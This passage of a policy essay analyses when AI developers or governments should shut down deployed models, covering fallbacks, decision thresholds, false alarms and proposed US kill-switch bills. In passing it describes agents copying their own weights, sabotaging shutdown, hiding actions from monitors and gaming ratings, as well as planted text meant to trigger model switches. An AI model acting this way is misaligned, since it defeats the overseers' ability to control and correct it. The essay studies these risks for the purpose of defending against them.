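A developer can test the older model's capacity by moving a growing share of real requests to it at a quiet hour, until it carries the full load. The developer should then repeat the test at a busy hour with only the urgent requests. Amazon also recommends using a backup constantly, because engineers may not discover a fault in a rarely used one until an emergency. A developer could do this by always sending, say, 5% of network-defence work to the older model.

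Amazon almost never uses fallbacks and prefers to make its main systems more reliable. This is a good approach to ordinary breakdowns, but it doesn't help when a model is running well and people can no longer trust it.

### Staff who are out of practice

People may also be a worse fallback than they used to be. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot growths called polyps. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The two groups of patients may have differed, so AI might not have caused the drop.

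In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. The less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after they stopped. The difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors' results barely changed.

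The Norwegian trial is more reassuring, because its comparison was planned in advance and followed the same doctors through all three stages. But these doctors still did every examination themselves. Neither study shows what happens to staff who hand a task over completely and don't do it for two years.

An employer can test how well staff would cope with a shutdown by scheduling regular shifts in which they work without the model. At the electricity supplier, the security team could respond to a staged break-in with the model switched off, and the company could compare the team's speed and mistakes with records from before it used AI. In a hospital, the model could keep checking doses in the background during the exercise and raise an alarm only if a pharmacist misses a dangerous dose. The hospital would learn how many mistakes its staff miss, with little extra risk to patients.

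### Attackers may trigger the switch on purpose

An intruder would want the defenders to use the older model if it is worse at catching intruders. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware containing text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to examine it. This technique doesn't defeat conventional detection tools.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to another model. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests. But a charge wouldn't deter someone who plants text in a victim's files, because the victim would pay it.

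A forged report of collusion could do more damage, since it might switch off the newest model for every customer. Before relying on a fallback, the developer should hire testers to try to trigger it with planted text and fake reports. The testers should measure how often these attempts succeed, how quickly anyone notices, and how many staged break-ins get through while the older model is in use. If one anonymous email is enough to move thousands of networks to a weaker defence, the developer needs to require better evidence before switching.

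### Who pays for spare capacity

Companies can usually save money by sharing backups, because they rarely all need them at once. If each of 100 customers has a 1% chance of a breakdown on a given day, spare capacity for a handful of them will nearly always be enough. But a shutdown cuts off all 100 at once, so the shared capacity has to cover everyone's urgent work, though not tasks like writing appointment letters or helping with homework. Until the spare chips are needed, the developer can use them for research it can interrupt.

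The developer should probably pay to keep an older model ready, because one model can serve all its customers. Customers should pay for their own staff and older software, since they know which tasks can't wait. Without a requirement, both may prepare too little. The developer keeps the savings, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never used its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that require customers to keep fallbacks, but note that some customers may still build inadequate ones. Contracts could therefore also require the results of a recent fallback test.

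Refunds help customers who lose the service, but they also give the developer a reason to delay a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs, with rules to stop companies from benefiting without contributing.

Anthropic covers part of the cost of a small-scale fallback, in which a conversation moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The new model has to read the conversation so far. Bricken and colleagues explain that this would normally cost at least 125% of the standard price, but Anthropic charges 10%.

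### Whether cheap fallbacks invite needless shutdowns

A good fallback makes it reasonable to shut a model down on weaker evidence, so more shutdowns will turn out to be false alarms. Similarly, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that a less capable model could answer them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut switches to the less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. Most of the earlier switches were therefore probably unnecessary.

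The original choice may still have been right. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A student who gets a slightly worse explanation of photosynthesis also loses much less than a hospital that has to change its dosing model overnight.

A fallback can reduce the total harm from shutdowns even if they become more frequent. If it cuts the cost of a shutdown from $100 million to $10 million, five shutdowns cost half as much as one did before. The developer would need more than ten to end up worse off, ignoring the cost of the fallback itself. But repeated false alarms could also lead customers to ignore the notices, or to stop calling in extra staff when one arrives. O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording false alarms and using them to adjust the monitoring, with a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown.

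## Weighing the risk against the cost

The amount of evidence a developer needs before shutting down a model depends on how much harm the shutdown would do, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how much of it the shutdown would prevent. Together, these determine a threshold probability. If the danger is more likely than that, a shutdown can be expected to do more good than harm.

### The threshold probability

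Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the model keeps running, and L the loss the catastrophe would cause. Let e be the share of that loss that a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown, which people bear whether or not the danger is real.

If the model keeps running, the expected loss is p × L. If the developer shuts it down, the expected loss is p × (1 − e) × L, plus C. Shutting it down is therefore better when p × e × L is greater than C, which means p must be above the threshold probability, C ÷ (e × L).

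Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and that a shutdown would avert half of this loss and cost $150 million (all these figures are invented). The shutdown is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.3%, which is $150 million divided by $50 billion. If a developer shuts the model down whenever the risk is just above this threshold, nearly all the shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary, but on average the $50 billion saved by the rare necessary one will outweigh the cost of them all.

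The threshold depends only on the ratio of a shutdown's cost to the loss it would avert. If pausing a research run costs $150,000 and would avert half of a $100 million loss, the threshold is the same 0.3%. A company therefore needs little evidence to pause an internal test that no customer relies on, because the pause costs little relative to the possible loss.

Doubts about whether a shutdown would work reduce e. If e were 0.24, as in the earlier example of several small doubts, the threshold would rise to about 0.6%.

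Weather forecasting and medicine use the same rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasts, traces it to Thompson in 1952: preparing for extreme weather is worthwhile when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from not preparing. In medicine, *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) calculates the probability of disease above which to treat by dividing the harm of the treatment by the product of its effectiveness and the harm of the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

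### Comparing shutdown with a narrower measure

Comparing shutdown only with doing nothing can make it look better than it is. Suppose the developer could instead disable one feature, which would cost $10 million and avert 40% of the loss.

| Response | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Beats doing nothing above | Beats the narrower measure above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower measure | $10 million | 40% | 0.025% | – |
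| Shutdown without a fallback | $150 million | 50% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Shutdown with a fallback | $30 million | 50% | 0.06% | 0.2% |

The last column divides the extra cost of the shutdown by the extra losses it averts. Without a fallback, the shutdown costs an extra $140 million and averts an extra $10 billion in losses, which gives 1.4%. With a fallback, the extra cost falls to $20 million, which gives 0.2%, excluding the cost of keeping the fallback ready.

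At a risk of 1%, a shutdown without a fallback has an expected net benefit of $350 million, so it is much better than doing nothing. The narrower measure is better still, with an expected net benefit of $390 million. With a fallback, the shutdown's expected net benefit rises to $470 million, making it the best choice.

The narrower measure looks good here because it averts nearly as much of the loss as the shutdown does. If nobody knows what is causing the problem, disabling one feature might avert only 10% of the loss. A shutdown without a fallback would then be the better choice at any risk above 0.35%.

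### How often an alarm is real

A developer can't observe p directly. It receives an alarm and has to estimate how likely the danger is to be real.

Suppose a real danger arises on 1 day in 1,000, and the developer's monitor detects 90% of these dangers but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days, the monitor would raise 90 alarms on the 100 dangerous days and 999 alarms on the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but ordinary days are so much more common that most alarms come from them.

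Even so, 8% is well above every threshold in the table, so the developer should shut the model down at each alarm unless it can quickly learn more. Three or four shutdowns a year would be unnecessary, at a cost of about $550 million. The shutdowns on dangerous days would prevent an average of about $16 billion in losses a year.

These benefits are large because the example assumes a $100 billion danger roughly every three years, which may be far too pessimistic. If one arose only every 82 years, about 0.3% of alarms would be real, and shutting down at every alarm would do no better than ignoring them all.

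Adding a second monitor to screen out false alarms could lose more money than it saves. If it dismissed 90% of false alarms, it would save about $490 million a year. But if it also dismissed 10% of real alarms, it would allow about $1.6 billion a year in losses that a shutdown would have averted. If real dangers were ten times rarer, those losses would fall to about $160 million, and the second monitor would be worth having.

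Missed dangers also matter most in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well machine-learning forecasts of volcanic eruptions would have worked in the past. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the forecasts could have cut losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms.

Ontake is a favourable case because closing hiking trails causes little disruption and the test included only one eruption. At Whakaari in New Zealand, the saving was about 36%. Shutting down a model that thousands of businesses use is much more disruptive than closing a trail, so a developer could justify far fewer false alarms for a danger of the same size.

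### Stopping first or investigating first

Investigating first may save the developer a needless shutdown, but the danger may grow in the meantime. Suppose that, if the danger is real, 5% of the avertable loss, or $2.5 billion, becomes unavoidable each hour. With an 8% chance that it is real, waiting an hour costs $200 million in expectation.

An investigation that settled the question in an hour would prevent a $150 million shutdown in the 92% of cases where the alarm was false. This saves $138 million on average, less than the $200 million cost of waiting, so the developer should stop the model first and investigate afterwards. Investigating first would be better if it took less than about 40 minutes. OpenAI's rule similarly allows time for a short investigation, requiring staff to pause a run unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

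If there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, waiting an hour has an expected cost of only $25 million, and investigating first is clearly better. Shutting the model down immediately and investigating for an hour first are equally good when the chance is about 5.7%. Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to test before treating. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first in between.

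Stopping the model before investigating makes more sense if a short shutdown is cheap. If the developer could restore the model after an hour at a total cost of $10 million, investigating first would make sense only if it took less than three minutes.

The developer could also take the narrower measure while it investigates. If that prevented four fifths of the hourly loss, waiting an hour would cost $40 million, plus $10 million for the measure, which is much less than the $150 million cost of an immediate shutdown. But a developer that doesn't know what is causing the alarm can't count on the measure to work.

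The loss may not grow steadily. When an agent is copying weights, nothing is lost until the whole file has been sent. A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second, so if the developer knows that the copying has just begun, it can investigate for an hour and still stop it in time. If the developer has no idea how far the copying has got, there is a 45% chance that the copy will finish within that hour. At p = 8%, the expected loss from waiting that hour is about $1.8 billion.

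At higher speeds, only an automatic stop like the one OpenAI is planning would be fast enough. But it would also stop the model at every false alarm, so automation works best when the stop is easy to reverse.

### When the probabilities and losses are guesses

Nobody can precisely estimate the loss from an AI catastrophe (L), and an estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. But the developer only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the threshold for shutting the model down. The table shows how that threshold changes with L when no fallback is available.

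| Loss from the catastrophe | Shutdown beats doing nothing above | Shutdown beats the narrower measure above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3% | 14% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | 0.14% |

If an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, doing nothing is a mistake in all three rows. But if the loss, L, would be only $10 billion, the developer should choose the narrower measure. In this example, a poor estimate of L could lead to the wrong response, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the alarm.

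Ardid and colleagues made a similar check by varying the costs of false alarms and missed eruptions over several orders of magnitude. The eruption forecasts still reduced expected losses across the plausible range of costs.

The probability may be even harder to estimate. Suppose a security team thinks p is either 0.1% or 10% and finds both equally plausible. For this rule, the right number is the ordinary average, about 5%, because the team sees an even chance that the risk is 10%. A compromise of 1%, which is ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher, would be too low.

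When a team averages its members' estimates, one very alarmed person can raise the result a lot. It would help for each member to write down an estimate and the reasons for it before hearing the others'. The company could later check how often alarms rated at 10% turned out to be real. There will be too few catastrophes to check estimates of catastrophe the same way, so some guesswork will remain.

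### Very unlikely catastrophes

A more serious objection is that a large enough L could justify any shutdown. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the threshold is 3 in a million. Valuing humanity's survival at a thousand times that lowers the threshold to 3 in a billion. Nobody can show that the risk from a popular model is lower than this, so the rule seems to require shutting down every model forever.

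A shutdown could also cause a catastrophe, for example by leaving power grids without their usual defences during an attack. If the shutdown adds a probability q of an equally large loss, the developer should shut the model down only when (p × e − q) × L is greater than C.

If p × e is one in a billion, nobody can estimate q well enough to know whether it is higher or lower. The shutdown might then increase the risk of the disaster it is meant to prevent, and a larger L makes this possible mistake worse. When a credible alarm puts p at 8%, p × e is 4%, and it's much easier to be confident that q is smaller.

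If a developer takes the simpler approach of ignoring any probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million, it should apply the cut-off to the whole period for which it plans to run the model. A risk of just under one in a million each day adds up to about 1 in 2,700 over a year, but a developer that applied the cut-off to each day separately would always ignore it.

Another approach, known in decision theory as maximin, ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, the worst outcome is a loss of $100 billion if the model runs and $50.15 billion if the developer shuts it down. Under maximin, the developer should therefore shut the model down even if the chance of danger is one in a trillion, which makes the problem worse.

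Treating a remote danger as likely also has drawbacks. Thorstad argues that concern about AI systems that people can't shut down has led to technical solutions with a high "safety tax", meaning they make models perform worse. Users would get that worse performance every day, whether or not the danger ever appeared.

The objection is a good reason to reject a shutdown justified only by how terrible a catastrophe would be. It is much weaker when there is specific evidence of danger, such as agents collecting passwords they don't need.

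### Putting deaths and money on one scale

Governments already put a price on a life, although some people will object to the practice. These prices differ widely. Ardid and colleagues cite $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States.

The monetary value placed on a life doesn't affect the threshold if both sides of the comparison consist only of deaths. Suppose a shutdown would kill 12 hospital patients, and the catastrophe would kill 8,000 people without a shutdown but 4,000 with one. The threshold probability is 12 divided by the 4,000 lives saved, or 0.3%.

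The price put on a life does matter if the shutdown costs only money. If it costs businesses $150 million and would save the same 4,000 lives, the threshold is 0.3% at the American price and 1.4% at the New Zealand one. Any decision about whether to shut the model down implies a price, even if the person deciding refuses to choose one.

There is also a moral difference between the 12 patients and the 8,000 possible victims. The patients would die because of the developer's choice, perhaps one made to protect strangers from a danger that didn't exist. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this kind of judgement by multiplying a treatment's harm by a weight. If the developer counts the patients' deaths three times as heavily, the threshold rises to 0.9%. Mathematics can't determine the right weight, but if the developer writes it down, other people can challenge it.

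### When people stop listening

A false alarm does harm beyond the shutdown itself if it leads people to ignore the next alarm. *Behavioral Fatigue* cites reports of people who died in wildfires, hurricanes and mudslides because they had stopped evacuating after several false alarms. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes driving experiments with mixed results. False alarms made people less likely to obey warnings in some experiments and made little difference in others.

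In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate how a weather forecaster should respond to this problem. In their simplest model, 10% of people obey a forecaster who warns once the risk reaches 10%, and 60% obey one who waits until it reaches 60%. If precautions cost very little compared with the loss, the forecaster should wait until the risk is about 58%, even though the ordinary rule would recommend a warning at 1% or less.

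This isn't a good reason for an AI developer to wait for a 58% risk before shutting down a model. The link between warnings and obedience is assumed rather than measured, and Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold for rare events usually saves less than 5%. A developer also doesn't need its customers to obey, because it can stop the model on its own servers.

The developer does need customers to prepare, though. If so many ignored the notices that C rose from $30 million back to $150 million, the threshold for choosing a shutdown over the narrower measure would rise from 0.2% to 1.4%.

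The developer's own engineers may also stop responding to alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most safety-critical workplaces make their alarms very sensitive to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, so operators may trust them less and respond more slowly.

It helps if the developer explains a false alarm to its customers. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) reports that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response to the next warning if they understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms are harder to recover from. The developer could also tell customers how likely the danger is to be real, since earlier studies cited in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) found that people often make better decisions when they know the probability.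 If a hospital knows that about 11 in 12 notices will be false alarms, it has less reason to feel misled by the first few.

### Automatic stops in stock markets and nuclear reactors

US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a financial collapse while prices are falling, because the exchanges agreed on these triggers in advance.

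Market-wide trading halts occurred four times in March 2020 and only once before that, in 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the four halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. It rejects a lower trigger of 5% because the industry had already tried triggers that were too low.

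The exchanges were partly judging their own rules, but there is other evidence that the halts helped. *Circuit breakers and market quality* finds that prices became steadier and trading became cheaper after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts were stabilising, although it finds that prices were more volatile in the first moments after reopening.

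China's experience was much worse. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% market move and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% move. On January 7, trading stopped for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reports that the regulator thought the halts had made prices more volatile. The two triggers were so close together that a short pause could easily lead to a full day's closure.

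An AI developer could choose measurable warning signs and start with a mild automatic response. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical antiviral case, the company automatically cuts off all but essential customers once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. People decide on the full shutdown later, after studying the strange requests.

The comparison with stock markets has limits. A fall in an index is easy to measure, but it can be hard to tell whether an agent scanning a network is attacking it or doing its job. When all US exchanges halt, traders can't simply move to another one, but an attacker may be able to switch to another company's model.

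Nuclear reactors also shut down automatically when certain measurements leave their safe range. Gruetzemacher favours similar circuit breakers for AI accidents and wants a damaged breaker to disconnect the system rather than leave it running. After a stop, the system should restart in a "safe mode" and stay in it until people have checked that the danger is gone.

Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for the most extreme responses, such as cutting off electricity across whole countries, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. Under the threshold formula, the authorities would also need to be at least 90% sure of the danger if cutting the power would do $45 trillion of damage and avert $50 trillion. A much weaker warning would be enough to justify pausing one model for 15 minutes.

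## Who decides, and what drives their decision

Whether a shutdown looks worthwhile depends on whose losses the decision-maker considers. A developer loses revenue when it stops a model, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so the developer may stop the model too late. A government may stop a model too readily, because it could be blamed for a catastrophe but bears almost none of the losses a shutdown causes users.

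The table uses the earlier example, in which a shutdown would cost $150 million and avert $50 billion of a $100 billion loss. Suppose the developer would bear $60 million of the cost and $500 million of the avertable loss, and a government official cares about only a tenth of the cost.

| Who decides | Cost they count | Avertable loss they count | They shut the model down above |
|---|---|---|---|
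| Someone who counts everyone's costs and losses | $150 million | $50 billion | 0.3% |
| A developer that counts only its own | $60 million | $500 million | 12% |
| An official who counts a tenth of the cost | $15 million | $50 billion | 0.03% |

If an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, this developer would keep the model running, even though shutting it down would have an expected net benefit of about $3.9 billion. If the chance is 0.1%, the official would shut the model down, even though that would have an expected net loss of $100 million.

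### Why a developer may wait

If courts made a real developer pay for all the harm, its share of the loss could be much larger than in the table. But victims might need years to prove that a particular model caused a power cut, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company before it had paid them all. Competition makes delaying a shutdown more tempting, because customers who move to a rival while the model is off may not come back.

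Developers have selfish reasons to be careful. A catastrophe could drive away most of a company's customers and lead to much stricter laws. A developer usually has the best evidence about its own model, but also a financial reason to interpret that evidence optimistically.

Lost revenue doesn't explain every delay in shutting down a model. On June 27, OpenAI's staff let a test continue even though no customer depended on it. A clear rule about when to stop would probably have influenced that decision more than the threat of a fine.

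Developers can also shut down a model too readily, because they don't bear all their customers' losses either. Suppose an old model earns $20,000 a day, and one of its last customers is a hospital that uses it to check drug doses. If someone finds a minor security flaw that would cost $1 million to fix, the developer may switch the model off, and the hospital would have to find another way to check doses.

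### Why a government may act on weak grounds

Officials know that many voters are afraid of AI. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. An official who leaves a dangerous model running could face a public inquiry. An unnecessary shutdown hurts thousands of businesses, but most of them will never learn that it was unnecessary.

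Sometimes decision-makers face pressure not to shut a model down. People can see the harm a shutdown causes, such as a hospital losing its dosing model, but not a catastrophe it prevents. Governments also want their own AI industries to succeed, and not all of them want shutdown powers. The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026).

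Governments may also lack the staff to check a technical claim, and so have to rely heavily on what companies tell them. Rasser says CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total funding since 2024, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

Some of those companies are competitors. The June order against Anthropic followed a private report from Amazon, which sells rival models. The report may still be right, and competitors are among the few organisations with the skill and the motive to look for flaws. The government should therefore accept such reports but have someone independent reproduce the result.

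Politics can also affect the decision, or at least appear to. In March, after Anthropic tried to restrict what customers could do with its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and a senior Pentagon official called its chief executive "a liar". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part in the June order. There is no public proof that it did, and Rasser doesn't base the case for reform on it. If an order looks like revenge, companies and foreign governments will be slower to believe the next warning, even if the danger was real.

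### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

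The bill covers an AI system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so the bill could not have applied to it before 2027. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year and to consider what each system can do.

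The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill lists four kinds of incident, shown here with invented examples.

| Covered incident | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | An agent changes the password that engineers need to stop it |
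| The AI does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | An agent cuts off a city's water for a week |
| The AI hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes the log entries showing which files it opened |
| Loss of control: the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent gets into its own weight files without permission |

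The bill's definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover a customer-service agent that hands out unauthorized discounts to improve its ratings, because that agent is pursuing an unintended goal. Few people would want the government to shut down a popular model over that, and the bill requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, still has a lot of discretion.

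The bill also encourages milder responses. When the department writes the rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, limit its computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move work to a backup system or an earlier version. It must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

These are good provisions, but they apply to the rules for companies, not to emergency orders. An order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't explicitly require the secretary to weigh the harm the order itself would do. If a model that guards hospitals' networks misbehaved, the department could order it shut down without first checking that the hospitals had a fallback.

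A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, which makes sense because an agent could otherwise finish copying its weights during the dispute. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order would have no expiry date, so a mistaken one could last until the secretary or the court lifted it.

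Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the $20 million fine would strongly deter it. But a system that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, more than the fine. For a company that size, the department's power to have the attorney general sue may matter more.

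### Waiting for an incident

The emergency power has a serious gap. The secretary can use it only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred".

An agent that gains unauthorized access to its own weights has already caused a covered incident, so the government could act before the agent copies anything. The government would have much more trouble acting early against cyberattacks by people. If someone published a universal jailbreak that helped anyone attack a power grid, the government would probably have to wait until the attacks had killed 10 people or done $100 million in damage, because the model itself wouldn't have sabotaged, hidden or pursued anything.

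Some supporters describe a wider power than this. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part about companies' technical abilities.

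Lieu's bill might not have applied to either the Hugging Face attack or the June suspension, although his office presents it as a response to both. The suspension followed a reported jailbreak with no known attack. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

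The Hugging Face attack would arguably count anyway, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have disputed this while the attack continued. The exclusion would be better if it covered only behaviour that stays inside the test. Removing it altogether would be a mistake, because companies might test less if every failed test became a federal incident.

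The government also can't respond to an incident that nobody has noticed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that, over ten trials, Anthropic's monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 reliably caught only eight of 40 simulated attacks and never caught 20 of them. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so real misbehaviour may be easier to catch.

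Even after a company notices an incident, 15 days is a long time to wait for a report. At 1 gigabit per second, an agent could copy a terabyte of weights about 160 times in that period. The developer has to act first when a danger is this fast, and a government order is mainly useful if the developer refuses or does too little.

The bill has not become law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill after the new Congress convenes on January 3, when Democrats will control the House and Lieu will chair their caucus. Lieu also plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

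### Acting on a warning, but for a limited time

Another bill before the House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary act before anything has gone wrong. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could have applied to OpenAI's research prototype. Rasser proposes a new, independent agency that would spend up to 72 hours checking a claim and could then issue a temporary order.

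| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies an emergency order | A covered incident that has already occurred | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage | A credible, acute threat |
| Who decides | The secretary of homeland security | The commerce secretary | An independent agency |
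| How long an order lasts | No limit | At most 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time | It lapses unless the agency issues a written finding within 30 days |

Time limits help because they end an order unless officials can still justify it. Two of the three proposals include them, but under the AI Kill Switch Act an order continues until someone lifts it. The FRONTIER Act also requires each order to state what would have to change for the government to lift it, so a developer would know what to work on.

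The FRONTIER Act also partly accounts for substitutes. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. But because other AI models don't count as such a source, a model's answers could count as a catastrophic risk even if every rival model gives the same ones.

The bill's main weakness is how little independent review it allows in the first 45 days. A developer can ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence, but the secretary chooses who runs it. Unless the developer has a constitutional claim, no court can review or suspend the first order until a final one replaces it. An order could therefore last two and a half times as long as the June suspension without a judge examining the evidence.

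Rasser's 72 hours would be enough to check many jailbreaks, because the agency would be testing one specific claim and would already have results from its own pre-release review of the model. CAISI has conducted more than 40 evaluations, so this wouldn't be entirely new work.

But three days is too long for some dangers. In the earlier example, where 5% of the avertable loss becomes unavoidable every hour, nothing would be left to save after 20 hours. The government could combine the two approaches by ordering a short pause immediately if the warning is specific and the danger is growing fast, then using the 72 hours to decide whether to extend it.

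Rasser also wants to protect the agency from political and commercial pressure. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, its money would come from Congress rather than industry fees, and several competing evaluators would check its work. These safeguards wouldn't guarantee good decisions, but they would make it harder for a company to get a rival's model shut down by lobbying an official.

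### Rules already in force

Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which is already law, allows the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

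California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 doesn't give the state the power to order a shutdown, though California can ask a court for an injunction, as it has in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

China requires providers of many public-facing models to register them and pass a security assessment before release. Its guidelines for AI emergencies, updated in September 2025, divide the work into preparation, monitoring for early signs, response and recovery. They also sort incidents into four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues consider the country's measures for preventing AI catastrophes underdeveloped. Chinese officials might still find it easy to switch off a domestic model, since they already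 control which ones can launch.

These reporting deadlines are all much shorter than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress could copy them without settling the harder question of who may order a shutdown.

The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state rules. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline in November that would instead keep more protective state laws. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens.

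### Objections to a mandatory switch

Klaassen and Frazier object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the secretary of homeland security, but it is less satisfactory on when to act, because its definition of loss of control covers trivial cases while the bill as a whole misses some urgent ones.

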